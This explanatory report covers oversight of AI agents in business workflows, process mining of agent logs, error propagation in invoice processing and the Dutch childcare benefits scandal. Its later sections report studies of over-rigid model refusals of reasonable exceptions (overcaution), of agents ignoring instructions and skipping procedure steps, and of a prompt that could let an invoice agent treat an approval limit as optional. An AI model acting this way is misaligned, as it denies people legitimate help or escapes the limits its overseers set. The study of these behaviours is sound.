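Human involvement is rare in the templates but normal in the deployed systems, largely because the two studies measured it differently. Tang and colleagues looked for an approval step inside the workflow file. Pan and colleagues asked about any human intervention, and 92.5% of the systems they surveyed served people rather than other software. If an agent sends an employee a suggested reply and she decides whether to use it, the developer would naturally report human involvement, but the workflow file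 might contain no approval step.

A company with customers also has something to lose if its system sends a wrong email, while someone who publishes a template loses nothing if a stranger's copy does. But developers answering the survey may describe how they expect people to review an agent's work, and busy people don't always review it that way. The survey is therefore better evidence of what companies intend, and the templates are better evidence of what a small firm gets if it downloads a workflow and switches it on.

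The studies agree about structure. In both, most models work inside a sequence that people laid out, and few plan the whole job themselves.

### Newer evidence on human involvement

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, from customers using Anthropic's models. Claude classified each call. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

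The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic cannot see later reviews in customers' own systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering and no other field supplied more than a few percent, so the figures are weak evidence about accounts departments. The 0.8% share of irreversible actions comes to about 8,000 in this sample alone.

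Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That works well for code, which a programmer can test and undo, but interrupting a payment is useful only before the money leaves.

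Surveys from later in 2026 cover more kinds of business, but they measure policy. In December, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reported that 41% of 1,754 senior leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported a survey in which 56% of organisations using autonomous agents let them make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier. Company policy rarely changes that fast, so some of the drop may reflect differences in who answered.

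According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six of 30 agent products, including n8n and Microsoft Copilot Studio, often start in response to an event, such as a new email, and run without human involvement.

### How process mining works

A firm can't learn from this evidence who decides in its own process. To find out, it can use process mining, a set of methods for reconstructing a process from its event log. The log is far more useful if it records the time of each step and also who or what performed it, and on what data.

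Suppose the firm's model reads every invoice and also recommends "pay" or "hold" on those over $10,000. One invented case might look like this:

| PDF | Time | Activity | Performed by | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10:02:11 | Read invoice | Model | $18,000, "hold" |
| 9 | 10:02:12 | Match | Rule | Gap of $0 |
| 9 | 10:02:12 | Send to manager | Rule | Over $10,000 |
| 9 | 14:31:05 | Open PDF | Manager | |
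| 9 | 14:33:40 | Approve | Manager | |
| 9 | 14:33:41 | Pay | Rule | $18,000 |

A week's log might contain ten PDFs, summarised here with one row each:

| PDF | Model's output | What happened | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | Matched and paid | |
| 2 | $800 | Matched and paid | |
| 3 | $7,500 | Matched and paid | |
| 4 | $1,900 | Match failed; clerk opened the PDF, corrected the amount to $9,100 and paid | |
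| 5 | Two invoices for $6,000 | Both matched and paid | |
| 6 | $15,000, "pay" | Manager approved without opening the PDF | |
| 7 | $22,000, "pay" | Manager approved without opening the PDF | Firm recovered the money |
| 8 | $11,500, "pay" | Manager opened the PDF and approved | |
| 9 | $18,000, "hold" | Manager opened the PDF and approved | Firm recovered the money |
| 10 | $30,000, "hold" | Manager refused without opening the PDF | |

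Process discovery builds a map of the process from the log alone, usually by counting which activity follows which. Here, four PDFs went straight from the match to payment, five to the manager and one to the clerk. If the map contained an arrow from reading to payment, the firm would know that a PDF had bypassed the match, regardless of the official procedure.

Conformance checking compares the log with the rules the process is supposed to follow, such as a rule that a manager must approve every invoice over $10,000. All ten PDFs pass the check, including PDF 5, a single $12,000 invoice that the model read as two invoices for $6,000. The log contains the model's reading, and the check does not test whether that reading is correct.

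Decision mining looks for the data that best predict which way a case goes at each branch in the workflow. After the match, it would find that cases over $10,000 go to the manager. It would also find that the model's recommendation predicts the manager's decision in four cases out of five. That is a useful warning sign, but she might have made the same decisions without the recommendation.

### Three measures of real authority

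The same ten PDFs yield three rough measures of the model's real authority.

**How often the model's output determined the branch.** A strict count includes a PDF only if its route depended on model output that neither a person nor an independent record had confirmed. Four of the ten PDFs qualify (5, 6, 7 and 10). The order confirmed the amount in the first three PDFs, the match caught the error in PDF 4, and the manager looked at the invoice herself in PDFs 8 and 9.

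This measure depends on how good the evidence is that someone checked. A manager may open a PDF without reading it, and one who knows a supplier well may not need to open anything. PDF 5 is also easy to miss, because decision mining would attribute its route to the $10,000 rule, which did work correctly. The firm has to trace the amount back to its source to discover that the model determined whether the rule applied.

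The answer also depends on which decision the firm is asking about. For six of the nine PDFs that led to a payment (1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7), the model's unconfirmed reading of the bank account determined where the money went.

People overrode the model on two of the ten PDFs. The clerk replaced its amount in PDF 4, and the manager rejected its advice in PDF 9. To count overrides, the software must link a person's action to the earlier output it replaced, and *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that production systems often don't record this link. If the clerk types $9,100 over $1,900 and the system keeps only the new figure, the record won't show that the clerk overrode the model.

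Overrides also differ in whether they keep the agent's underlying decision, and *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that reviewers record this. A manager who approves a payment but changes its cost category has refined the agent's result, while one who pays an invoice the agent marked "hold" has replaced it. Only the second case shows that the model lacked authority over the payment.

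The firm later reversed two results by recovering the payments for PDFs 7 and 9. The first payment had followed the model's advice and the second had gone against it, so the firm should calculate the reversal rate separately for cases the model determined and cases where someone overrode it. Here the rates are one in four and one in two, but there are too few cases for the difference to mean anything.

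Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, give standard formulas for how many cases are enough. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence, the number needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

For a share near 40% and a margin of five percentage points, that comes to 369 invoices. Rare routes require a separate calculation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a route that occurs once in a hundred invoices, the firm needs 299 invoices, the smallest *n* for which (1 − 0.01)*ⁿ* is below 0.05.

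Even with enough cases, the firm would have little to compare itself with. *Adoption Telemetry* found no general figure for how often people override agents. Clinicians dismiss about 90% of automated alerts, but an alert that interrupts a doctor is very different from work that someone has delegated. Vendors of customer-service agents report that between 2% and 26% of cases go to a person, but *Adoption Telemetry* treats these figures as marketing claims because each vendor defines a resolved case differently.

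### Do agents follow the procedure?

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents, often to check whether an agent followed its instructions. Fournier and colleagues ran a toy calculator 290 times on the same sum, using three agents: a manager, one that broke the sum into steps and one that calculated. The instructions told the manager to delegate the work and never to use the arithmetic tools itself, but in most runs it used them anyway. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools fixed the problem, which supports the case for enforcing a limit in software.

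They also distinguish two reasons why a route might divide. At a decision point, the instructions call for a choice, while at a variation point the model behaves differently from one run to the next without being instructed to. If an invoice agent sometimes emails the supplier about a missing order number and sometimes searches for it, with no instruction covering this, the model is making a decision that nobody meant it to make. To tell the two apart, they asked a language model to match each division to the instructions. In their example, it classed a division as a decision point even though nothing in the instructions explained why two agents took turns doing the work, so someone would need to check its answers.

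In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) at SAP, the business software company, ran a larger simulation. Eighteen practitioners dealt with four agents running an imaginary coffee shop, which produced 371 cases. The researchers converted the agents' records into a standard log format that ordinary process-mining tools can read, and the tools could show departures from policy and differences between runs. They had induced some of the failures themselves, so the log cannot be used to estimate how often agents break rules in practice.

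Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the procedure as formal rules about the order of events. For example, G(search → F cite) requires that whenever the agent searches, it must eventually cite something. G means "at every point" and F means "eventually". Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (weight of the rules it broke) / (weight of all the rules).

In tests of seven models on artificial arithmetic tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of steps. Qwen3-Next-80B complied better than most, with a score of 0.874, but was right only 43% of the time. Checking only the results would therefore miss many failures to follow the procedure. For example, if an agent skips the match but pays the correct amount, the accounts will show no error.

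Some of the same rules can also block an action before it happens. Software can enforce "no payment before a match" at the moment of payment, but it can detect that an agent has broken "every held invoice eventually gets an answer" only once the case is over.

In one setting, the software blocked an offending action and warned the agent, but allowed the action if the agent repeated it exactly. The model therefore still had final authority, although it rarely repeated a blocked action. Compliance improved for five of the seven models. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations and produced the lowest compliance for four models, because they had no chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real transaction halfway could itself cause harm.

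### Do the designers or the model shape the route?

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns agents' records into finite-state machines, which map the states a system can be in and the moves between them. The method gives each type of action one state, adds a starting state and draws an arrow wherever one action followed another. It then drops most arrows for moves that occurred only once. Maps built from twelve public datasets had only 7 to 43 states.

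Researchers built one map from the runs of four language models on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and it accounted for every step each model took. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model does. If so, designers would have much of the real authority, as Bovens and Zouridis argued about the Dutch systems.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because a map drawn from all four models' runs will naturally contain nearly all the moves each model made. How well a run fits the map also doesn't depend on how often the model chose each route, so one model could approve most refunds and another refuse most of them, and both would fit perfectly. The result suggests that designers determine which routes exist, but it doesn't show who decides which route a case takes.

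Features drawn from the maps also predicted which runs would fail, with a best score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A firm might use such predictions to choose which cases a person should see.

### Can past behaviour become a rule?

El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, turn records of past runs into mostly fixed workflows. To do this, they need to know which steps depend on which. Their system accepts a dependency only if a later step used a value that could have come from just one earlier step. They tested a simplified version on 15,775 known dependencies in travel-planning dialogues. It found 94% of them, and 93% of those it reported were correct. Assuming that each step depends on the one before was correct only 58% of the time. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) also warns that the order of events can mislead. A manager's approval may follow the model's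 recommendation in every case without depending on it.

In one example, agents requested money through the payment app Venmo in three separate runs, using 34 calls to the software. The compiled workflow needed 11. El Yadouni and Li then tested the workflow by building it from two runs and trying it on the third, and it passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one run, which needed a way of finding the recipient that the other two had not used. In that run, the workflow stopped and escalated instead of guessing. Hand-written rules filled in some of the details, so this was not a test of the compiler alone.

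In another example, the system stopped without producing a workflow because the records showed that agents had changed a playlist but not whether they had added or removed songs. Stopping was right, because this kind of compiler turns what earlier agents happened to do into a rule for later cases. It therefore affects the last of the five decision rights, the power to change the rules. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* notes that researchers have not yet defined what evidence from a log should be enough to authorise an action.

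None of this work on agents' logs reports results from a live business process. The evidence comes from a toy calculator, a simulated coffee shop, artificial arithmetic, questions about computer code and public research datasets. It shows that the methods can find skipped steps and unplanned choices, but does not estimate how often either happens when an agent handles a company's invoices.

### What logs cannot show

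A log records that a manager approved an invoice at 14:33, but not why. It also doesn't show why a model made a decision, even when it includes the model's written reasoning. The practitioners in Vu and colleagues' study considered access to an agent's reasoning an important requirement. El Yadouni and Li treat that reasoning only as supporting evidence, which seems wiser, because an explanation is another output of the model and may not describe what produced the decision.

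A log can sometimes rule out an explanation for a model's answer. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find certain functions in codebases, and checked whether every name in an answer had appeared in something the model looked up. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers passed the check. The log shows that the model's searches did not fully support these answers, but it cannot show where the rest came from. Memory from training is a likely source.

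Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not contain sufficient evidence. They looked for, among other things, a record of what the agent had permission to do. Without that record, an analyst who sees that an agent never paid an unmatched invoice cannot tell whether the software prevented the payment or the agent chose not to make it.

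Logs also contain little information about cases that nobody escalated. PDF 5 has no override or reversal because no one looked at it. The firm can find such cases by having someone check a random sample of invoices that went through without review. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do something similar with answers that scored well.

A log also does not show what would have happened otherwise. El Yadouni and Li first concluded that their Venmo workflow needed two ways of finding a recipient, since past agents had used both. When they ran each one separately, one worked in every case. No log can show whether the manager would have refused PDF 6 if the model had recommended "hold". The firm could estimate the model's influence by hiding its recommendation on a random selection of invoices and comparing the manager's decisions with and without it.

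A low override rate is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a manager overrides one recommendation in a hundred. She may be catching every error of a model that is wrong 1% of the time, or only a tenth of the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time. In the second case, nine bad decisions in every hundred get through. This can happen even if she isn't lazy, because under Aghion and Tirole's theory she has little reason to check proposals that are usually right.

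Reversals do not fully resolve the ambiguity, because the firm reverses only the errors it finds and considers worth correcting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting other evidence, such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also describes a more direct test, in which the firm plants wrong proposals among the real ones and blocks them from taking effect. Of 50 planted errors, the first manager should catch nearly all and the second about five. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because a manager who catches an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier may still approve a familiar supplier's invoice with one wrong digit in the bank account number.

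## How does a model's error spread through steps that work correctly?

If a model misreads a bank account number, every later step in the payment process can work correctly on the number it receives, and the firm still pays the wrong account.

### From a misreading to a wrong payment

A format check compares a value with a pattern. It rejects a due date of 45 March but accepts 31 March even if the date on the invoice is 13 March.

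A small error can change an invoice's route if it moves the amount across a threshold. Suppose the model reads an invoice for $10,004 as $9,996. The $8 gap is within the $10 tolerance, so the match passes. The misread amount is also below the $10,000 limit, so the invoice never reaches the manager. Underpaying by $8 hardly matters, but the manager has no chance to notice anything else wrong with the invoice.

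Writing a model's output into a record usually removes any sign of uncertainty. A model may assign a 70% probability to its reading of an account number, but the record has a field only for the number. The entry then looks the same as one with a probability of 99.9%. If the 70% is accurate, three in ten such entries are wrong, and later steps cannot tell which entries were uncertain.

Later steps may then treat the record as evidence. Suppose the model reads the account number on a supplier's first invoice, and the firm copies it into its supplier file and checks every later invoice against that file. If the model misread the number, later invoices will pass when it repeats the mistake and fail when it reads the number correctly. This comparison is therefore a good exit check only if the number in the file came from somewhere other than the model.

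Until step 4, the firm can correct any of this by editing a field. After the payment, it needs help from its bank and the recipient.

### What a confidence score loses on the way

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey how signs of doubt travel through systems built on language models. A sign of doubt can be a probability, a warning or a score from a second model. To use one properly, a later component needs to know what it is about, what decision it can support and whose doubt it expresses. Xia and colleagues argue that this context often disappears at the boundary between components, and they describe three ways it can happen:

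- **Semantic drift** changes what the score means. A 0.93 probability that every character is right might become "high confidence" and then a green tick.
- **Object drift** changes what the score is about. A manager might take the tick to mean that the invoice is genuine, although the model only scored its own reading.
- **Role mismatch** gives the score a bigger job than it can support. A firm might introduce the score to sort the clerks' queue, which only requires riskier invoices to come first. If it later pays everything above 0.9 automatically, the 0.9 itself has to be accurate.

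The score could be accurate in the first two cases, and good enough for its original purpose in the last, so testing the model alone would miss the problem. Xia and colleagues recommend checking the points where a score passes to another component, triggers an action or enters a lasting record. A richer signal, such as a range of probabilities, would preserve more information, but they point out that it is harder to pass between components than a single number.

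Their survey classifies these losses but does not measure how often they happen. They also found far less research on what people and organisations do with scores than on how models produce them.

### What happens when later steps trust the record

In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured what happens when an agent starts with the wrong record. They wrote 200 artificial office workflows. In a typical one, an agent finds a customer's account, adds a note, changes the renewal date and emails the account's owner. They planted a wrong record at the start of 160 of these and ran each with eight models, making 1,280 runs per setting.

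| Setting | Wrong actions | Unnecessary requests for clarification | Runs with every action right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Software makes later steps reuse the first record | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| A second model rereads the original request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

Without a safeguard, agents sometimes recovered from the planted error. Forcing them to reuse the first record prevented this and tripled the number of wrong actions. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.5, whose wrong actions rose from 52 to 442. A wrong account could also lead to a wrong email address, because an agent that correctly looked up the account's owner would find the wrong person.

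Rereading the request prevented most wrong actions but added almost two unnecessary questions for each wrong action it prevented. That is worthwhile for payments but probably not for adding notes to a file.

Reusing the first record can also prevent errors. When Suresh Babu and Indukuri planted no error, agents that began with the right record later switched to a wrong one in 18% of workflows. The same software prevented all of these switches. Because the software keeps whatever value it starts with, a firm should verify that value before locking it.

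The tasks were deliberately hard and the newest model tested is now a year old, so these error rates are a poor guide to those of a current invoice system. The effect of fixing the record should be more similar in a current system, because it comes from ordinary software repeating the stored value.

### Forty wrong payments or five hundred

Suppose the firm receives 50,000 invoices a year and the model misreads 1% of them. With assumed rates for the two checks, the errors fall like this:

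| Stage | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the invoices | | 500 |
| Format checks catch 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Matching catches 80% of the rest | 160 | 40 |

The firm pays 40 invoices wrongly, or one in 1,250. If the errors are unrelated, the total will usually be between about 28 and 52, and the finance director can budget for it.

Now suppose all 500 errors come from one supplier's new template, which prints a sister company's bank account beside the supplier's own. The model picks the wrong account every time. The number has the right format and the match does not cover account numbers, so all 500 invoices pass both checks and the firm makes 500 wrong payments instead of 40.

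The catch rates of 60% and 80% were averages over many kinds of error, so they are a poor guide to one error repeated 500 times. If a check can detect that error, it will probably catch every copy. If the two rates are taken as the chances that each check can detect a new template's error, the firm has a 92% chance of making no wrong payments and an 8% chance of making 500. The expected number is still 40, but the actual number in any year would be 0 or 500. If the match also misses everything the format check misses, the chance of 500 wrong payments rises to 40% and the expected number to 200.

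Errors from a single template are, however, easier to find. A clerk who examines 100 random paid invoices has about an 8% chance of finding at least one error when 40 payments are wrong and a 63% chance when 500 are. Sampling a few invoices from each supplier whenever its template changes would make finding these errors even more likely. A second model that rereads the page may add little, because the same layout could mislead it too.

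### When ten steps at 99% give 90.4%

The formula that Qi and colleagues applied to 50 decisions gives 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, for ten steps at 99%. Changing its assumptions, which are independent errors at a constant rate with none caught, gives very different results:

| Assumption about ten steps | Cases with every step right | Wrong steps per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% errors, none caught | 90.4% | 10 |
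| The same, but checks catch and fix 80% at once | 98.0% | 2 |
| All ten steps fail together in 1% of cases | 99.0% | 10 |
| One error makes every later step wrong | 90.4% | 53 |
| Error rate rises from 1% at step one to 10% at step ten | 56.5% | 55 |

The formula is too pessimistic when checks work or when errors cluster in the same few cases. A badly scanned page may spoil every field on one invoice and leave the other 99 untouched. Some errors also disappear without a check, because a later step ignores or corrects the wrong value. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) therefore scores its 500 chains of two or three agents on recovery as well as amplification. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), which covers six multi-agent workflows, separates changes in what agents pass on from changes in the final result.

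Multiplying the same accuracy rate across every step overestimates how many runs will succeed when later steps are harder. In the runs where Suresh Babu and Indukuri planted no error and the agent had at least three actions to take, the error rate was 3% for the first two actions and 28% for the third. If accuracy had stayed at 97% for all three actions, about 91% of runs would have been right throughout, but the errors at the third action meant that no more than 72% could have been. Part of the jump comes from the design of the test, which hid names or added similar records after the first step. Real workflows create the same difficulty when a later instruction refers only to "the account".

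The formula also counts a case with one wrong step the same as a case with ten. In the table, an error that carries forward leaves the headline figure at 90.4% but produces more than five times as many wrong steps. A firm that has to repair each of those steps should count them directly.

### Undoing a finished step

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This suits changes that take milliseconds. But an invoice may wait three days for a manager, and the database can't lock the affected records for that long without delaying other work.

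*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Each short transaction *Tᵢ* takes effect as soon as it finishes and has a compensating transaction *Cᵢ* that offsets it. If *T₃* fails after *T₁* and *T₂* have finished, the system runs *C₂* and then *C₁*. In the invoice process, *T₁* might enter the invoice in the accounts and *T₂* might set aside the budget. If the bank then rejects the payment, *C₂* releases the budget and *C₁* adds an entry reversing the original, which remains in the accounts.

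A saga begins compensating when a step fails. A misread account number causes no failure, so every step finishes and the saga counts as a success. Someone has to discover the error before any compensation can begin.

Even then, compensation may not restore what the firm had. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers classify each action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit permission for the last group. The firm can fully reverse an entry in its own accounts. It can partly compensate for an overpayment to a regular supplier by deducting it from the next invoice, although the staff time spent is lost. It cannot make a supplier forget a competitor's prices that an agent emailed by mistake, or recover money that a criminal has already withdrawn.

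Agents make compensation harder because nobody knows beforehand which steps they will take. *SagaLLM* (2025) records each operation's inputs, outputs and dependencies so that the system can later run the right compensations in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensation for each operation, which could introduce another error while the system is trying to recover. A fixed list of compensations would be safer for payments, since the firm knows all its payment actions in advance.

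*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If the firm finds a wrong account number in the supplier file, it could use those links to list every payment that used the number. The survey also warns that restarting an agent may repeat a payment instead of compensating for it. Of the 435 works it examined, only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

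### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance in 2005. The tax authority paid it in advance and calculated the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents could end up owing money. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, traces the later disaster partly to choices from this period. The Council of State, which advises on new laws and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet left it out, in effect because the benefits office had to operate like a machine and exceptions would interfere with that.

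In 2009 the tax authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the entire allowance when parents had not paid their own share of the childcare costs. He said it could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case individually, but he called the strict option "arguable". The tax authority chose the strict option, and the Council of State did not object. Officials later also applied it to administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

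The learned model came later. The tax authority used it from April 2013 to November 2019 to select new applications and changes for manual handling, according to a government letter on 1848.nl, a site that carries parliamentary documents. The model used several dozen indicators and learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that low-scoring applications went through automatically. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones without knowing why the model had flagged them, and the tax authority suspended payments as soon as an application was selected.

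One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch privacy regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax authority later received a fine. A research report sent to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) describes a further analysis of an indicator called "age-BSN", named after the Dutch citizen service number. This indicator also had a discriminatory effect, and the people selected for manual handling were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

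#### What the model did

The model influenced whose payments stopped and who had to submit more documents, and it put more of this burden on people without Dutch citizenship. This seriously harmed even parents who later proved their case. The score estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, but it did not set anyone's debt. An official then decided what any inaccuracy meant. Amnesty International reports that officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error was. A score about inaccurate forms thus became the first step towards an accusation of fraud, which resembles the object drift that Xia and colleagues describe.

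#### What the rule did

The all-or-nothing rule enlarged errors. In a hypothetical case, childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents pay only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. They have paid for 95.8% of the care, so a proportionate rule would reclaim about €417. The all-or-nothing rule would reclaim the full €10,000, or about €417 a month over the standard 24 monthly instalments. Families on low incomes received the largest allowances and so faced the largest debts.

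The rule did this damage before the model existed. In December 2012 the Council of State left the practice of full recovery in place, and the responsible minister then agreed to reclaim full allowances from parents connected with a childcare organisation called De Appelbloesem. The model came into use four months later. A more accurate model could have made matters worse, because it would have found more missing signatures and so led to more full recoveries under the rule.

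#### What officials and courts did

Officials also selected families without using a score. When the tax authority suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, it sometimes stopped the allowances of all the parents there before investigating them individually. The House of Representatives inquiry found that senior officials assumed, without supporting figures, that 80% of such parents were in the wrong. In one case, known as CAF 11, they continued even after concluding there was no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Amnesty International describes another case in which a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

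Managers had a financial reason to continue, because the benefits office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing incorrect awards. Officials refused about two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans on grounds of malice or gross negligence, often without a second person reviewing the decision. According to Amnesty International, they assumed malice or gross negligence by default for any parent already marked as a fraudster who owed more than €3,000.

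The courts should have been an independent check, but the tax authority treated the Council of State's early rulings as proof that its approach was lawful, and the court kept upholding it. The inquiry concluded that the two had effectively reinforced each other for years. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second inquiry criticised the court for upholding the approach even after the disastrous consequences were known. The court changed course in October 2019 and apologised in 2021.

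Most of the financial ruin therefore appears to come from the repayment rule and officials' decisions, while the model added discrimination in who was checked. These reports don't show exactly how much harm each caused. The first parliamentary inquiry did not cover risk profiles, and Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

#### Trying to compensate

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. Nearly six years later, the compensation process is still unfinished. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

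The compensation process has also produced errors. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, these payments total at least €600 million, and the mistakes slowed help for the real victims. The number of people compensated is therefore a poor measure of how many the scandal harmed.

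Money also cannot reverse an eviction or a childhood spent in debt. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) questioned the government about a judgment published on 25 November 2026. The children of one affected parent had sued, and a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they themselves had suffered.

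## Do models follow rules too rigidly or too loosely?

Dutch officials reclaimed whole childcare allowances over missing signatures because they read the rule as allowing no exceptions. Language models tend to apply stated limits in a similar way, more strictly than most people would. But models often skip steps in long procedures.

### A cent over the limit

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave people and models ten short scenarios. Each describes a policy and a case that breaks it, followed by a yes-or-no question. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. Each scenario has six versions that differ in how serious the breach is or how good the excuse is. The price of the flour, for example, ranges from $25 down to $10.01.

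The 303 human participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions. The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| Flour at $10.01, limit $10 | 92.3% |
| Running a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
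| Food stamps today for a family earning $151 a month, limit $150 | 79.1% |
| Returning a shirt that arrived torn, when returns must be in original condition | 72.7% |
| Pizza delivery 10.01 miles away, limit 10 miles | 59.6% |
| Pizza delivery 25 miles away, same limit | 9.4% |

The models mostly refused, and in many versions they refused nearly every time. People were significantly more lenient than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's Gemini models, the most lenient of the four, in 48. People also became more lenient as the breach got smaller, while most models treated a cent over the limit much like $15 over it.

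### Teaching a model to make exceptions

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to bring the models closer to people. They measured the remaining gap as

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ |*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*|,

where *mᵢ* and *hᵢ* are the shares of the model's answers and of people's answers that refuse version *i*, and *N* is the number of versions. A model that never buys the $10.01 flour is 92.3 percentage points away from people on that version.

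Telling a model to reason within an ethical framework hardly helped. When asked to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the budget. Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly more, cutting the gap for one GPT-4o model from 45.3 points to 40.6.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, worked much better. The examples were the participants' own answers, with or without their explanations.

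| Gap from people, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained with explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explained answers per scenario than from 303 unexplained ones. Gemini did slightly better with unexplained answers, so only one model's results support collecting explanations. OpenAI's platform also rejected many of the training sets, which left GPT-4o with only four or five scenarios to train on.

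The last row is the fairest test, because in the two rows above it the models trained on some of the answers they had to match. Its results suggest that the models learned something general. When the researchers shuffled the versions within each scenario, the match with people got worse, so the models had not simply learned to say yes more often. Some of the remaining gap is noise, since with only 50 people per version, even a perfect imitation would typically miss by three to six points.

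*From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) proposes a prompt instead of fine-tuning, which needs data and access to the model. The prompt instructs the model to separate the user's goal from the stated rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the results of following and breaking it, and then decide. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 without it and 15 when told to think step by step. For instance, it agreed to buy a laptop for $1,501.50 on a $1,500 budget.

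A difference of three scenarios on one model is weak evidence, and Khan set the expected answers. The prompted model's only "wrong" answer was to refuse to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had expected it to agree but then praised the refusal, which shows how uncertain the right answers are. The prompt also lets the model decide which rules are binding, which gives it more power than is apparent. An invoice agent could classify the $10,000 approval limit as a soft guideline and pay a $10,050 invoice without the manager's approval.

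Feedback is another possible remedy. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes agents that treat a written policy as fixed, so they fail whenever the text differs from what the organisation really requires. Its system stores corrections from past cases and closed up to 82% of the gap between the agents and a human who knew the real requirements.

### Are the people right?

The gap is a fault in the models only if people gave the right answers. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The scenarios gave them a job title but rarely said whether the job came with the power to waive the policy, and a yes-or-no question rules out phoning the friend or asking a manager. An employee without authority to make exceptions may be right to refuse. If the $150 income limit for immediate food stamps is set by law, a counsellor cannot waive it out of sympathy, even for an applicant who is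 one dollar over.

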